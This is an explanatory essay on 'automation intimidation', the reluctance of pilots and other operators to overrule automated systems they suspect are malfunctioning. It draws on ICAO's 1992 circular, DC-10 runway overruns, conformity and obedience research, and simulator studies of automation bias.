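# Automation intimidation: why operators hesitate to overrule automated systems

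## What ICAO wrote about automation intimidation

Automation intimidation is an aviation safety term for the reluctance of some pilots to interfere with an automated process despite some evidence that it is malfunctioning. For example, an airliner may be on approach with its autothrottle, which sets engine thrust automatically, holding a speed far above the one the crew chose for landing. The captain is looking at the airspeed indicator, which shows the excess speed, and could disconnect the autothrottle with one press of a button and pull the throttles back by hand. Instead, the captain leaves it engaged, and the aircraft touches down too fast and too far along the runway.

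The captain may not have registered the figure, may have registered it and concluded that the autothrottle was right, or may have thought the autothrottle was probably wrong and left it alone anyway. The runway overrun looks the same in each case, but the remedy differs. Better monitoring might help a captain who failed to notice the figure, but it would not help one who noticed and held back.

The term reached a wide aviation readership through *Operational Implications of Automation in Advanced Technology Flight Decks* (1992), also known as Circular 234, published by the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), the United Nations agency that sets international standards for air transport. ICAO did not write about a stronger reading of the term, in which the machine has a kind of authority and disagreeing with it feels presumptuous, as correcting a specialist might feel to a junior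 employee.

### The circular and the list behind it

In 1986 ICAO's Assembly passed a resolution on flight safety and human factors, the study of how people work with machines, procedures and each other. A series of short digests followed, according to the foreword of ICAO's *Human Factors Training Manual* (1998), and Circular 234 was the fifth. ICAO wrote it mainly for training managers and for pilots and other operational staff, and left equipment design and certification to a later digest. The Airbus A320, the McDonnell Douglas MD-11 and the Boeing 747-400 were new at the time. Pilots who once had direct authority over every aspect of control now managed computers that did much of the flying. ICAO deliberately concentrated on the problems of automation, but said at the outset that the benefits far outweigh them.

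The digest was practical guidance, not research. ICAO compiled it with the help of a study group, whose adviser on the digest was Earl Wiener, a University of Miami professor who also worked with NASA. It drew on accident summaries, pilots' reports and an August 1988 workshop where people from industry and government discussed problems of design, training and procedure (Norman and Orlady, 1989, *Flight deck automation*). ICAO gave no figure for how many pilots hesitate to overrule automation, or how often.

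The term "automation intimidation" is older than the circular. The Society of Automotive Engineers (SAE), which also works on aircraft, had a committee on human behaviour, G-10, made up of pilots, engineers and human factors specialists from airlines, manufacturers, the US Air Force and several US agencies. In 1985 the committee set up a subcommittee on flight deck automation, which identified more than 60 concerns. ICAO reported that the subcommittee sorted them under nine headings: automation intimidation, automation complacency, the crew's awareness of the situation, captains' ability to keep their authority, the pilot's role in an automated aircraft, pilot selection, training and procedures, the design of the crew's controls and displays, and other issues.

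"Intimidation" therefore began as a heading over some unknown number of those 60 concerns. ICAO did not reprint the concerns, so it is hard to know what the subcommittee meant. ICAO instead printed its own nineteen-entry elaboration of the list, emphasizing matters that concern operational staff. The elaboration included entries for over-reliance and distrust, neither of which had its own category on the G-10 list.

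Some other specialists of the period did not use the word. Captain Harry Orlady, a retired United Airlines pilot who also advised ICAO's study group, listed controversies over the new aircraft for Flight Safety Foundation's *Advanced Cockpit Technology In the Real World* (1991). His list included the captain's authority, pilot selection, training, and boredom and complacency, but not intimidation.

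An idea from the 1988 workshop is closer to the situation that ICAO described. *Aviation Safety/Automation Program Conference* (Morello, 1990) includes a summary by Susan Norman of NASA, who listed "soft failures" among the lessons from airline operations. In a soft failure, the automated system indicates no failure, yet something is clearly wrong. The pilot has no warning light to point to, and has only their own reading of the instruments as grounds for doubting a machine that seems to be working normally.

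### The paragraph, clause by clause

ICAO gave automation intimidation four sentences and two examples. The sentences open, rather unexpectedly, with hardware. Intimidation "results in part because of an increase in system components", and the more components there are, the likelier it is that one of them will fail. The arithmetic is simple enough. If each of *n* components has an independent chance *p* of failing on a given flight, the chance that at least one fails is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*. With *p* at one in 10,000, that comes to about 1 per cent for 100 components and about 9.5 per cent for 1,000. (These numbers are only an illustration, and backup units mean that many single failures do no harm.)

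The number of components is an odd explanation for intimidation. More parts mean more failures, and so more occasions when a pilot might have to step in, but they do not obviously make the pilot more timid. The next sentence begins with "However", and ICAO probably meant that failures are more likely than they used to be, yet some pilots hold back. On that reading, the number of components affects how often the problem can arise but hardly explains why pilots hesitate.

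ICAO's definition is that some pilots "remain reluctant to interfere with automated processes, in spite of some evidence of ...". The loose wording affects which cases count. Reluctance is a state of mind, so a pilot who hesitates for ten seconds and then takes over would count, but one who never touches the controls because nothing seemed amiss would not. "Some evidence" is well short of proof, and ICAO did not specify how the pilot interprets it. A captain who sees an excessive speed and wrongly blames a faulty indicator also has some evidence of malfunction.

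ICAO attributed automation intimidation partly to inadequate training and partly to management pressure. Inadequate training could leave pilots unsure of the automation or of their own flying. In the circular's training chapter, ICAO noted that pilots used only a few of the available features because they did not know enough about the rest. A pilot who does not know what a system should be doing can hardly be sure that it is doing something wrong. ICAO also wrote there that practice with the automation failed would give pilots more confidence in taking manual control early. A pilot who has not flown an approach by hand for months can be fairly certain that the autothrottle is wrong and still trust it more than their own flying.

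ICAO discussed this fear under a different heading, "reversion to manual control", where it described pilots as reluctant to take over from automatic systems because they fear they have lost the necessary skills. Under "over-reliance" it described crews as reluctant to disconnect the automation when things go wrong, because they have got used to how useful and how good it is. Much the same behaviour therefore appears under three headings in one document, attributed to lost skill, to habit and, under "automation intimidation", to a mixture of poor training and management pressure. "Automation intimidation" is closer to a label for one of several overlapping problems than to the name of a distinct condition that ICAO had isolated.

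ICAO does not explain "management pressure". It might have meant company rules that favour automation, a chief pilot who asks awkward questions after a disconnection, or pressure to keep to the timetable. Whatever it meant, the only authority in the paragraph is human, so a pilot who leaves the autothrottle engaged for fear of management is deferring to management rather than to the automation.

### The reading that ICAO did not supply

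ICAO did not discuss presumption in the four sentences. It did not write that pilots feel inferior to the machine, credit it with rank or expertise, or feel that overruling it is like insubordination.

It is not clear who first read the paragraph that way. The word "intimidation" is a likely cause, since to intimidate is to frighten or overawe, and anyone who sees the label without the paragraph will naturally picture a pilot cowed by a computer. Other parts of the circular may have contributed, such as a question ICAO quoted from pilots, "who is in command, the aircraft or me?" But ICAO presented it as a sign of frustration with awkward equipment, and a pilot who asks it sounds annoyed rather than deferential.

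A likelier source of the presumption reading is the authority gradient, the difference in authority between two people who work together, such as a captain and a first officer. ICAO explained the term when discussing crew resource management (CRM), which trains crews in communication, challenge and shared decision-making. When a domineering captain flies with an unassertive first officer, the gradient is steep, and the first officer may keep quiet about a mistake. ICAO's concern about automation was nearly the reverse. First officers often handled the computers better than their captains did, so authority could shift towards the junior pilot and flatten the gradient. The presumption reading instead puts the computer in the captain's role. That might be a good idea, and it can be tested, but it is a hypothesis somebody added to ICAO's text.

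It is also too imprecise to test as it stands. Psychologists distinguish informational influence, in which people change their answer because they think another source is better informed, from normative influence, in which they go along with others to avoid disapproval, whatever they privately believe. A pilot who says "It would be presumptuous to overrule the autopilot" could mean either that the autopilot is probably right or that colleagues and managers would think badly of someone who switched it off.

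### Two examples that do not quite fit

ICAO's first example is a landing at Boston Logan airport. The captain of a DC-10 airliner decided to accept and maintain the autothrottle's excessive airspeed. The aircraft landed about 2,800 feet past the displaced threshold (the point where the landing area begins), ran off the far end of the wet runway and slid into shallow water.

Two pages earlier, ICAO had described another DC-10 accident, at New York's John F. Kennedy airport in 1984. The crew let the autothrottle hold a speed 40 knots above the correct approach speed, touched down 4,700 feet along an 8,000-foot runway and ended up in the mud. In both accidents, the crew let the autothrottle hold too much speed, landed long and fast, and overran the runway. Yet ICAO classified the New York accident as over-reliance and the Boston accident as intimidation.

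ICAO's wording provides a little basis for the difference. It referred to the Boston captain's "decision to accept" the speed, which suggests that he had noticed it. It wrote that the New York crew were monitoring a limited instrument, one that shows only whether the aircraft is fast or slow, with valid airspeed indicators a few inches away. That sounds more like looking in the wrong place. *Human-Centered Aircraft Automation* (Billings, 1991), a NASA guide to automation design, also cited the New York landing, among cases in which automation was working at its limits or unreliably and either devices had given no warning or crews had not detected the problem. Even so, ICAO gave no reason for the Boston captain's decision. He may have been reluctant to interfere, or he may equally have thought that the speed was acceptable. ICAO's account fits either explanation, so the example does not show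 intimidation.

The other illustration, a captain's report from a study that Wiener published in 1989, fits less well. A first officer was making a practice autoland, a landing that the autopilot flies by itself. The aircraft was about to land ten knots below the proper threshold speed and was still slowing. Its nose was twelve degrees up and rising, but the company recommended seven degrees. The captain told the first officer to abandon the landing and climb away, and the first officer answered that it was an autoland. The captain took over at about five feet, and the crew found out at the gate that an electronic engine control had been faulty.

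In a sentence ICAO italicized, the captain blamed the first officer's "attitude that some computer would do it all". That attitude is confidence in the automation. As far as anyone can tell, the first officer saw no reason to intervene, rather than suspecting a problem and hesitating to act. He also does not seem easily intimidated, since he had just argued with his captain a few feet above the runway. The evidence is second-hand, because the captain could report only what the first officer said and did, and the first officer may have had doubts he did not voice. On the report as it stands, though, this is complacency as ICAO describes it, in which people become so sure the automation will work that they grow less vigilant.

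That leaves an awkward result. ICAO defined a behaviour and then gave no clear case of it.

### What became of the term

ICAO reused material from the circular in its 1998 manual, which it called an edited compilation of the digests. The manual's chapter on flight deck automation begins almost word for word as the circular does, but with slightly more cautious wording. In 1992 ICAO wrote that automation "has made" aircraft operations safer and more efficient; in 1998 it wrote that automation "has the potential to make" them so. The chapter also has a section called "Issues and concerns in automation", which was the title of the circular's chapter containing the intimidation paragraph. It is therefore plausible that the paragraph was kept, but the matching title does not establish this, since the editors changed some of the text.

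ICAO's current web guidance on human performance in automated systems does not include the word "intimidation". In it, ICAO warns that people may come to over-rely on automation that consistently performs well, and that this can contribute to a loss of skill. It also warns of "automation surprises", in which the system does something the user did not expect, and asks designers to give people the information they need to calibrate their trust. ICAO says people responsible for a task must have the authority to carry it out and the controls to intervene, such as a manual override. This guidance is relevant to pilots who might have to overrule a machine, but it does not cover unwillingness to do so.

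The behaviour has received more attention than the term "automation intimidation". Abbott (2015), of the US aviation regulator, the Federal Aviation Administration, told her audience in *Some Lessons Learned About Flight Deck Automated Systems* that pilots sometimes rely too much on automated systems and "may be reluctant to intervene". She put both in a single bullet point, without ICAO's distinction between over-reliance and intimidation.

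A newer term, automation dependency, also reflects the fear of lost skill. *Cockpit Automation*, an article on the aviation safety site SKYbrary, applies it to pilots who are fully confident of controlling the aircraft only when they have the full automation to help them. A working paper for the 40th session of ICAO's Assembly used the same term and linked it explicitly to intervention, stating that pilots need manual flying skills for confidence as well as competence, and to take control when automated systems do not function as intended. In this account, pilots doubt their own ability rather than being in awe of the machine, although the two might look the same to an observer in the cockpit.

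### Four questions

Because so many of the names overlap, it helps to ask four questions about any particular case: did the operator look at the relevant information, notice that something was off, judge that the automation was wrong, and act on that judgement by overriding it? Overriding means rejecting or reversing what the system recommends or does, or disconnecting the system.

Automation complacency is mostly a failure to keep watch because the operator is confident that the automation will work. AeroSafety World (2010), the magazine of the Flight Safety Foundation, described a pilot who trusts the automation too much and then neglects to supervise it. ICAO printed an account by a pilot who relied on the autopilot to slow the aircraft at 10,000 feet, and was well below that height before he realised that he was still doing 300 knots. ICAO's definition is a little wider because it includes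 people who become "excessively tolerant of errors", and they may have noticed the error.

Automation bias is the tendency to favour automated advice over contradictory information from other sources. Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita (2024), in *AI Safety and Automation Bias*, treat it as a form of over-reliance that can persist despite such information. It can lead to commission errors, in which the operator acts on a wrong recommendation, and omission errors, in which the operator misses a problem because the automation did not flag it. Billings described how crews become prone to omission errors. Designers installed altitude alerts and similar warnings as a second line of defence, but pilots came to use them as the first after long periods of dependable service.

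Distrust has the opposite result. When the operator's assessment differs from the machine's, the operator follows his own, sometimes wrongly. ICAO blamed much of this distrust on nuisance warnings, such as those from the first systems that alerted crews to approaching terrain. Over-reliance, the broadest of these terms, means depending on automation more than its performance in the situation warrants. It can result from a crew not looking, not noticing or misjudging.

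| | Looked? | Noticed? | Judged the automation wrong? | Overrode it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Automation complacency | Too little | Late or never | Usually not | No, or late |
| Automation bias, commission error | Often | Sometimes | No | No |
| Automation bias, omission error | Too little | No | No | No |
| Distrust | Yes | Yes, or thought so | Yes, sometimes mistakenly | Often |
| Over-reliance | Varies | Varies | Usually not | No, or late |
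| Automation intimidation | Yes | Yes | At least suspected it | No, or after hesitating |

The last row is stricter than ICAO's text, which requires only "some evidence". The strictness is useful because operators can't be intimidated out of overruling a machine unless they at least suspect it is wrong. The clearest form of automation intimidation is compliance despite doubt, which means following an automated system while still thinking it may well be wrong.

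ICAO also printed a report from a pilot who did overrule the automation. Leaving Newark, he expected the autothrottle to reduce power when the aircraft levelled off at 4,000 feet, but it did not. He pulled the throttles back by hand, the system pushed them forward again, and after some struggle he disconnected it. While trying to cancel the resulting warning light, he pressed the wrong button and turned towards another airport's airspace. Overriding automation has risks of its own, so a pilot who hesitates is not always being irrational.

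A "no" in the last column does not prove reluctance, either. According to SKYbrary, situations that call for a manual override can be hard to understand, startle the crew, and suddenly increase their workload and stress. A pilot may doubt the machine but fail to act because there is no time, or because nobody taught them which button to press.

The column about judgement is the hardest to fill in. Flight recorders preserve the airspeed and when the pilot disconnected the autothrottle, if he did. Investigators usually have to rely on what he said, in the cockpit or afterwards, to learn whether he thought the autothrottle was wrong while it was engaged.

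## Why an operator who doubts a machine may still comply

A captain who thinks the autothrottle is probably wrong may still have good reasons to leave it engaged. He may expect to fly the approach even worse by hand, or remember that the autothrottle was right the last ten times he doubted it. He may also be thinking about what the chief pilot will say, or who will be blamed if he is mistaken. These explanations predict different responses to a change in, for example, the captain's manual skill or the number of people watching.

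### Trust in the machine and confidence in oneself

John Lee and Neville Moray proposed in the early 1990s that operators use automation when they trust it more than their own ability to do the job by hand, and take over when they trust themselves more. Lee explored this idea in his 1992 doctoral thesis, *Trust, self-confidence, and operators' adaptation to automation*.

Low trust is therefore not enough to make someone override. Suppose a captain puts his trust in the autothrottle at 40 out of 100, and his confidence in flying this approach by hand at 30. He has serious doubts about the machine and keeps it engaged, because he has even more serious doubts about himself. A colleague with the same trust of 40, who flew by hand yesterday and puts her own confidence at 70, disconnects it. (The numbers are invented, and it is not obvious that a 40 for a machine and a 30 for oneself are in the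 same units.)

The model explains the fear of lost flying skill that ICAO described, and that fear is partly justified. ICAO also warned that people need time to prepare mentally and physically when they take over, and that inactivity under automation makes their first efforts worse. A captain who has watched the autothrottle for five hours is probably right to expect to fly clumsily at first.

But a captain may have confidence in his diagnosis without having confidence in his ability to act on it. He can be sure that the speed is too high and unsure that he can fix it, or the other way round. Lee and Moray's comparison is about control, so it applies best to a captain who has the right diagnosis but doubts his manual skill. He may also overestimate what intervening requires because he treats the choice as all or nothing. ICAO printed a report from a pilot whose autothrottle failed to respond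 as the speed fell on approach. He disconnected the autopilot and flew by hand, but ICAO remarked that adding thrust manually would have been enough.

Lee's later review with Katrina See, *Trust in automation*, distinguishes analytic, analogical and affective processes in trust. Roughly, people reason about how a system performs, judge it by its resemblance to things they already trust, and have feelings about it. A captain could therefore work out that the autothrottle is wrong and still feel comfortable with it. In experiments on a simulated industrial process, though, operators' trust fell at any sign of incompetence in the automation, even one that did not affect overall performance. If pilots are similar, a visible malfunction should lower their trust quickly, and a pilot who still hesitates to intervene either started with a great deal of trust or has very little self-confidence.

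Task difficulty should matter too, since a pilot who is happy to hand-fly on a calm day may not be in a gusty crosswind. Patton (2023) studied difficulty alongside trust and self-confidence in *The Influence of Trust, Self-Confidence and Task Difficulty on Automation Use*. None of these variables involves rank or disapproval. If Lee and Moray's model were complete, a captain would behave the same way alone as with the chief pilot in the jump seat.

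### When deferring is the better bet

An operator who defers to the machine is sometimes making a sensible judgement. Suppose an automated system is right 99 per cent of the time, and an instrument that works independently of it is right 95 per cent of the time. In 10,000 cases, we would expect only the instrument to be wrong about 495 times and only the system to be wrong about 95 times. When the two disagree, the system is therefore about five times as likely as the instrument to be right.

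Take 10,000 flights. The system is wrong on 100 of them, and on 95 of those the instrument is right and contradicts it. The system is right on the other 9,900, but the instrument is wrong on 495 of those and contradicts it anyway. That makes 590 contradictions, and the system is at fault in 95 of them, or about 16 per cent. If the system's error rate is *m* and the instrument's is *i*, the general formula, an application of Bayes' rule, is:

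P(system wrong, given a contradiction) = *m*(1 − *i*) / [*m*(1 − *i*) + (1 − *m*)*i*]

So an operator who sees the contradiction should raise the estimated chance that the system is wrong from 1 per cent to 16 per cent, but should still think the system is probably right. That estimate depends heavily on how good the contrary evidence is. If the instrument is also right 99 per cent of the time, the chance that the system is wrong is 50 per cent. If the instrument is right 99.9 per cent of the time, the chance is about 91 per cent. If two independent instruments, each right 95 per cent of the time, both contradict the system, the chance is about 78 per cent.

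This is informational influence, which complicates the idea of complying despite doubt. According to *Influencing and Conforming*, a chapter of a psychology textbook, informational influence normally ends in private acceptance, where people actually change their opinions. A fully persuaded operator has no doubt left, but persuasion can be partial. The operator at 16 per cent still has a doubt worth taking seriously, yet complies and need not feel intimidated.

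The 99 per cent figure is the weak point in this reasoning because it is an average over mostly ordinary flights. If the system is right only 80 per cent of the time in conditions like today's, a conflicting reading from the same 95 per cent instrument makes the system about 83 per cent likely to be wrong. An operator who reasons from the average will defer far too much in those conditions. The instrument also has to be independent, because a second display fed by the same faulty sensor adds no evidence.

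People can also blame the wrong thing. ICAO described a Boeing 747 that partly lost power in one engine over the Pacific in 1985. The crew took no action, and when the autopilot could no longer correct the yaw, the aircraft rolled almost upside down and fell into a near-vertical dive. The instruments showed the extreme attitude correctly, but the crew at first believed that the instruments had failed. The mistake was perhaps not as strange as it sounds, because instruments do fail and aircraft are very rarely upside down.

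### Other people in the room

The other social explanation is normative influence, or fear of disapproval. The best-known experiments on it are Solomon Asch's. *Opinions and Social Pressure* (Asch, 1955) describes putting one college student in a group of seven to nine and asking everyone to say aloud which of three lines matched a fourth. The answer was obvious, but the others were working for Asch, and on 12 of the 18 trials they all gave the same wrong answer before the student's turn.

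People matching such lines on their own make mistakes less than 1 per cent of the time. Asch's 123 students gave the majority's wrong answer 36.8 per cent of the time, though about a quarter of them never did. Some told Asch in interviews afterwards that they had quickly decided they were wrong and the majority was right. Many suspected that the others were just following the first speaker, or had been fooled by an optical illusion, but went along anyway. Some took their disagreement as a sign of a general defect in themselves, which they wanted to hide. The students who suspected the majority was wrong but still went along with it are quite similar to the captain who doubts the autothrottle.

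The effect is real, but its strength varies. FORRT's *Conformity*, a chapter from a group that promotes reproducible research, describes a close 2023 replication in which people again conformed to answers they knew to be wrong. Bond and Smith (1996), in *Culture and Conformity*, pooled 133 studies from 17 countries and found that conformity in the United States had declined since the 1950s.

Asch's results don't obviously support the idea that one machine could intimidate a pilot. With a single opponent, the students made errors only 3.6 per cent of the time. Two opponents raised this to 13.6 per cent and three to 31.8 per cent, but adding more made little difference. An autothrottle is at most one opponent. A first officer who doubts the autothrottle while the captain and the company's procedures both support it is perhaps closer to facing a majority, but only one of those three opponents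 is a machine.

Deutsch and Gerard (1955), in *A Study of Normative and Informational Social Influences upon Individual Judgment*, tried to separate the two kinds of influence. They ran versions of Asch's task with 101 students at New York University. In one version, students sat together and spoke their answers. In another, they sat behind partitions and pressed buttons, so in principle nobody could tell who had answered. Each student faced 24 trials on which the others were wrong.

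| Situation | Average errors in the majority's direction |
|---|---|
| Face to face | 7.08 |
| Anonymous | 5.92 |
| Anonymous, but on a team competing for theatre tickets | 12.47 |
| Anonymous, after writing one's own answer on an erasable pad | 3.90 |
| Anonymous, after writing it on a signed sheet for the experimenter | 1.38 |

Anonymity reduced errors only modestly, though some students had not realised that they were anonymous. The average was still well above the figure of less than one error that Asch reported for students judging alone. Deutsch and Gerard attributed the remaining errors to informational influence, since other people's judgments are usually decent evidence about the length of a line. Belonging to a team doubled the errors, even behind partitions, and seven of the fifteen team members mentioned feeling obliged to the others. This result is slightly worrying for cockpits,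 where two people also share a goal, but the stakes are much higher than the theatre tickets offered to the teams.

Students also yielded more when they had to judge the lines from memory, and those who began with the memory trials kept yielding more afterwards, even when they could see the lines. An operator who defers to a machine early, when the evidence is unclear, may find it harder to stop deferring when the evidence improves.

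Deutsch and Gerard imagined someone comparing two lines and then learning that a measuring instrument, which he believed to be infallible, had given a different result. He might well change his mind, they wrote, but this "could hardly be called a normative influence except in the most indirect sense". Bond later reviewed 125 studies of Asch's type in *Group Size and Conformity* and argued that normative influence is likely to be stronger when people answer publicly and face to face, and informational influence when they answer privately and communicate indirectly. A pilot reading a display is closer to the private case, at least until someone else in the cockpit gives an opinion.

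### Whether a machine can have authority

The presumption reading of intimidation requires something more like a superior than the peers in Asch's majorities. Stanley Milgram's obedience experiments are a closer match. For *Behavioral Study of Obedience* (1963), Milgram told 40 men they were taking part in a study of memory. Each man had to give another person an electric shock for every wrong answer, moving up one switch each time on a panel of 30, from 15 to 450 volts. The other person was an actor and got no shocks. At 300 volts he pounded on the wall, and after 315 volts he went silent.

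When a participant hesitated, the experimenter used up to four set phrases, from "Please continue" to "You have no other choice, you must go on". He could not enforce them, but 26 of the 40 participants still went to 450 volts, many of them sweating, trembling and stuttering. Psychology students who had read a description of the experiment predicted that about 1 per cent would go that far.

*Obedience to Authority* (Milgram, 1974) reports that some participants were completely convinced that what they were doing was wrong but still couldn't bring themselves to break openly with the experimenter. Milgram attributed this partly to politeness, their promise to help, and the awkwardness of walking out. Participants also came to see the experimenter as responsible, and told interviewers that they had only done as they were told.

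Milgram's obedience experiments do not fully explain why a captain who doubts an autopilot might still comply with it. Milgram's participants doubted whether an act was moral, whereas the captain doubts whether a machine is accurate, and following a reliable source is a much better response to doubt about accuracy. The experimenter, unlike an autopilot, was also a person who could be disappointed in the participants, and obedience fell sharply when he was not present.

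People may also obey authority at work against their own professional judgement. JoVE's *Milgram's Obedience to Authority*, a teaching text, describes a 2008 study by Martin and Bull in which midwives privately answered a questionnaire about good practice in delivering babies. A senior midwife then asked junior ones to do something they had said they opposed, and most did. Because the juniors had written down their views beforehand, the researchers could tell that they had not simply agreed with the senior midwife all along. The authority was a person, however, so the study does not directly show that people defer to machines.

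Milgram's idea of "counteranthropomorphism" might extend to machines. He used the word for the habit of treating systems that people made and run as if no people were behind them. One of the experimenter's phrases was "The experiment requires that you continue", and one participant kept repeating that it had got to go on. Milgram thought the man had lost sight of the person who wanted it to go on. If an experiment can seem to make demands of its own, perhaps an automatic landing system can too. This is the best theoretical argument for the presumption reading, but counteranthropomorphism is an interpretation of what participants said, and Milgram's experiments did not isolate its effect.

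A simpler possibility is that operators defer to the people behind the machine, who may disapprove if it is overruled. For an autopilot, these people include the captain who engaged it, the managers who wrote a procedure requiring it, and the engineers who certified it. A first officer who disconnects an autopilot that the captain has chosen is overruling the captain, so an ordinary authority gradient between two people could look just like deference to a computer. ICAO's "management pressure" would fit this explanation.

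The two possibilities are hard to tell apart by asking operators how they feel. Deutsch and Gerard allowed that normative influence can come from a person's expectations of himself, and that failing to meet them produces anxiety or guilt. A pilot who thinks of himself as someone who follows procedures may therefore feel guilty about disconnecting the autopilot in an empty simulator, even if he doesn't regard the autopilot as a superior.

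People in these experiments resisted pressure far more often when someone else dissented. Asch's students made only a quarter as many errors when one partner answered truthfully. In *Liberating Effects of Group Pressure*, Milgram (1965) added two actors who posed as fellow participants and refused to go on. With them present, 36 of 40 people defied the experimenter at some point, compared with 14 of 40 without them. If the pressure in the cockpit is social, a colleague who says "I don't like that speed either" should help a great deal. Yet 27 of the 36 told Milgram that they would have stopped anyway, and since only 14 of 40 stopped without the actors, some of the 27 were probably wrong. People are poor at judging how others influence them, so operators' accounts of why they did or did not override a machine may be unreliable too.

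Experimenters have since tested obedience to machines directly, and that evidence matters more than any analogy with Milgram.

### Politeness

People can find it awkward to contradict someone even when they don't feel overawed. Penelope Brown and Stephen Levinson's politeness theory starts from "face", the public image that people want to keep and generally help each other to keep. Contradicting people threatens their face. According to the theory, the threat grows with the social distance between the two people, the listener's power over the speaker, and the size of what the speaker is asking for or implying. Speakers soften their message more as the threat grows.

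A pilot may soften "Disconnect the autothrottle" to "Speed looks a bit high", and then to "Is it gusty today?" Each version is more polite and easier to ignore. In 1982 a Boeing 737 with ice on its wings crashed on take-off from Washington National airport. ICAO mentions the accident as a common illustration of the limits of human decision-making. During the take-off roll the first officer remarked more than once that something did not look right, then said that maybe it was fine, and never told the captain to stop. He may have been softening a firm opinion for the captain's benefit, or he may equally have been expressing real uncertainty.

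An operator can still speak up bluntly. ICAO printed a report of a flight at 41,000 feet, above a thunderstorm, in which a faulty engine reading led the autothrottle to close one throttle slowly. One pilot noticed that the speed was 20 to 25 knots too low and told the captain, and the crew narrowly avoided a stall.

Politeness explains why people soften or delay challenges to each other. It explains less well why a captain who is flying the aircraft doesn't press a button, since that requires no conversation, unless people are also polite to machines. Byron Reeves and Clifford Nass argued in *The Media Equation* (1996) that people do apply social habits to computers, without believing that computers have feelings. In studies of this kind, people rated a computer's performance more favorably when they answered the questions on that computer than on a different one.

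Giving a kind rating carries no risk, but a captain who lets an aircraft touch down 40 knots too fast is risking his life. Politeness towards an autothrottle would probably rarely stop him from overruling it. It might matter more in an office, where the stakes are lower and the software's messages are politely worded.

### Who gets the blame

An operator can also comply out of self-interest. Let *p* be the operator's probability that the machine is wrong. If he complies and the machine is wrong, it costs him *A*. If he overrides and the machine was right, it costs him *B*. Assume for simplicity that being right costs nothing either way. Complying then has an expected cost of *pA*, and overriding has an expected cost of (1 − *p*)*B*. Overriding is cheaper when *pA* > (1 − *p*)*B*, which rearranges to:

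*p* > *B* / (*A* + *B*)

An operator can err by overriding a machine that is right or by complying with one that is wrong. If both mistakes are equally bad for him, he should override when the machine is more likely wrong than right. If a needless override is four times as bad for him as a wrongful compliance, he should wait until he is 80 per cent sure the machine is wrong. These weightings are illustrative, not measured.

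The same formula gives a much lower threshold for overriding when applied to safety. If the harm from an accident is 100 and the harm from a needless go-around (abandoning the approach and climbing away) is 1, the threshold is 1/101, or just under 1 per cent. The operator in the earlier example has seen a contrary instrument and puts the chance of machine error at 16 per cent. He should override for safety, because complying has about 19 times the expected harm, but if he would be blamed equally for either error, complying better protects his own record. He may therefore make the more dangerous choice even if he judges the evidence correctly and is not in awe of the machine.

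An operator could well be blamed more for a needless override than for wrongly following the machine. If he followed it, he can point to the machine and to the procedure that told him to use it, but he can defend an override only by his own judgement. People might instead be harsher on an operator who followed the machine and ignored his own instruments, and experiments on blame have tested which choice draws more blame.

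A needless override is also more likely to be noticed than wrongful compliance. Passengers, controllers and the airline see a needless go-around at once, while most wrongful compliance ends in a slightly untidy landing that nobody asks about. If only one wrongful compliance in 20 comes to light, and both mistakes bring equal blame when discovered, a pilot trying to minimise blame would need to be about 95 per cent sure the machine was wrong before overruling it.

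This explanation is weaker for pilots, for two reasons. First, they are on board, so *A* includes their own deaths, and blame should matter relatively more to someone who approves loans or reviews scans in an office. Second, overriding can itself be dangerous, so lost skill can change which choice is safer as well as how the captain feels about it. If a captain is so out of practice that a needless takeover would do 20 units of harm on the safety scale instead of 1, the threshold rises to about 17 per cent, and at 16 per cent it is slightly safer to leave the automation engaged.

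### Telling the explanations apart

Compliance looks the same whatever the reason for it, so researchers can distinguish between the explanations by changing one condition and seeing whether operators override the machine more often.

| If the operator complies because of... | Overriding should increase when... | It should change little when... |
|---|---|---|
| Low confidence in manual control | The operator practises by hand | Nobody is watching |
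| Deference to a reliable source | The operator gets a better independent instrument, or learns that the system is unreliable in these conditions | Nobody is watching |
| Fear of disapproval | Nobody can tell who overrode, or a colleague also objects | The operator practises by hand |
| Politeness to a colleague | The operator can act without having to contradict anyone aloud | The penalty for a needless override falls |
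| Fear of blame | The penalty for a needless override falls | The operator practises by hand |

Some of these changes would affect more than one explanation. Anonymity removes both disapproval and blame, so to separate them an experimenter would have to keep the observers and remove the penalty, or keep the penalty and remove the observers. A colleague who agrees that the speed is too high offers moral support but also a second opinion, which should make a rational operator more confident that the machine is wrong.

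In one version of his experiment, Asch got round the second problem by adding a dissenter who picked a line even further from the right answer than the majority's. The dissenter gave the students no useful information, yet their errors fell to 9 per cent. The equivalent in a simulator would be a colleague who objects to the automation for an obviously mistaken reason. The objection should make it easier for a pilot who feels social pressure to overrule the automation, but have no effect on one who is only weighing evidence.

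The presumption reading is the hardest to test. An experimenter would have to show that operators still comply when they are nearly certain that the machine is wrong, know that they can do the job by hand, and face no penalty or audience. The experimenter would also have to rule out habit and confusion about the controls.

Any such test has to establish what operators believed before they acted, but the obvious method, having them write it down, would probably also reduce the compliance that the test is meant to explain. Deutsch and Gerard's students yielded less when they wrote down their answers. Even writing on a pad that they wiped clean after each trial cut their errors by about a third.

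## Experiments with faulty automated advice

An experimenter can decide when an automated aid will be wrong and make sure that participants have the evidence to notice. Psychologists have run such experiments with students, pilots and doctors since the 1990s. Participants often follow the wrong advice, in some studies most of the time. The reason is harder to establish, because most of these experiments recorded what people did, not what they were thinking at the time.

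### A false engine fire

Mosier, Skitka and colleagues, in *Automation Bias* (1998), reported a simulator study of pilots who flew aircraft with glass cockpits, in which screens replace most dials. According to Aviation Today's *Safety in Avionics* (2000), the simulated flights ran from Los Angeles to San Francisco, with displays much like those of a Boeing 747-400. At one point, the screen that reports faults to the crew showed an engine fire that did not exist. During preparation, the experimenters had reminded the pilots that they could check five other indicators of an engine fire.

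Nearly all the pilots shut the engine down. Yet on a questionnaire afterwards, they said that the message alone was not enough to diagnose a fire, and that without other signs it would be safer to leave the engine running.

Mosier and colleagues also found that pilots describing their decisions tended to remember cues that they would have expected with a real fire but that the simulator had never shown. The pilots knew the rule they broke, but one who believed he had seen a second sign of fire thought he was following it, so he was not complying despite doubt. He had either not checked for a second sign or checked carelessly, and he falsely remembered seeing one.

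The pilots gave these accounts after the flight, which weakens that evidence. A pilot who had doubted the message and shut down the engine anyway would have a motive to remember a second warning. The false memories therefore make intimidation less likely but don't rule it out. The experiment gives a reliable answer to only the last of the four questions: did the operator look, notice, judge the automation wrong, and override it?

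It also had no group of pilots flying without the alerting system. Aviation Today mentions another simulator study that did compare two kinds of equipment. In that study, 75 per cent of crews with electronic checklists that automatically sensed the state of the aircraft shut down an engine, compared with 25 per cent of crews with paper checklists. The automatic checklist seems to have made a large difference.

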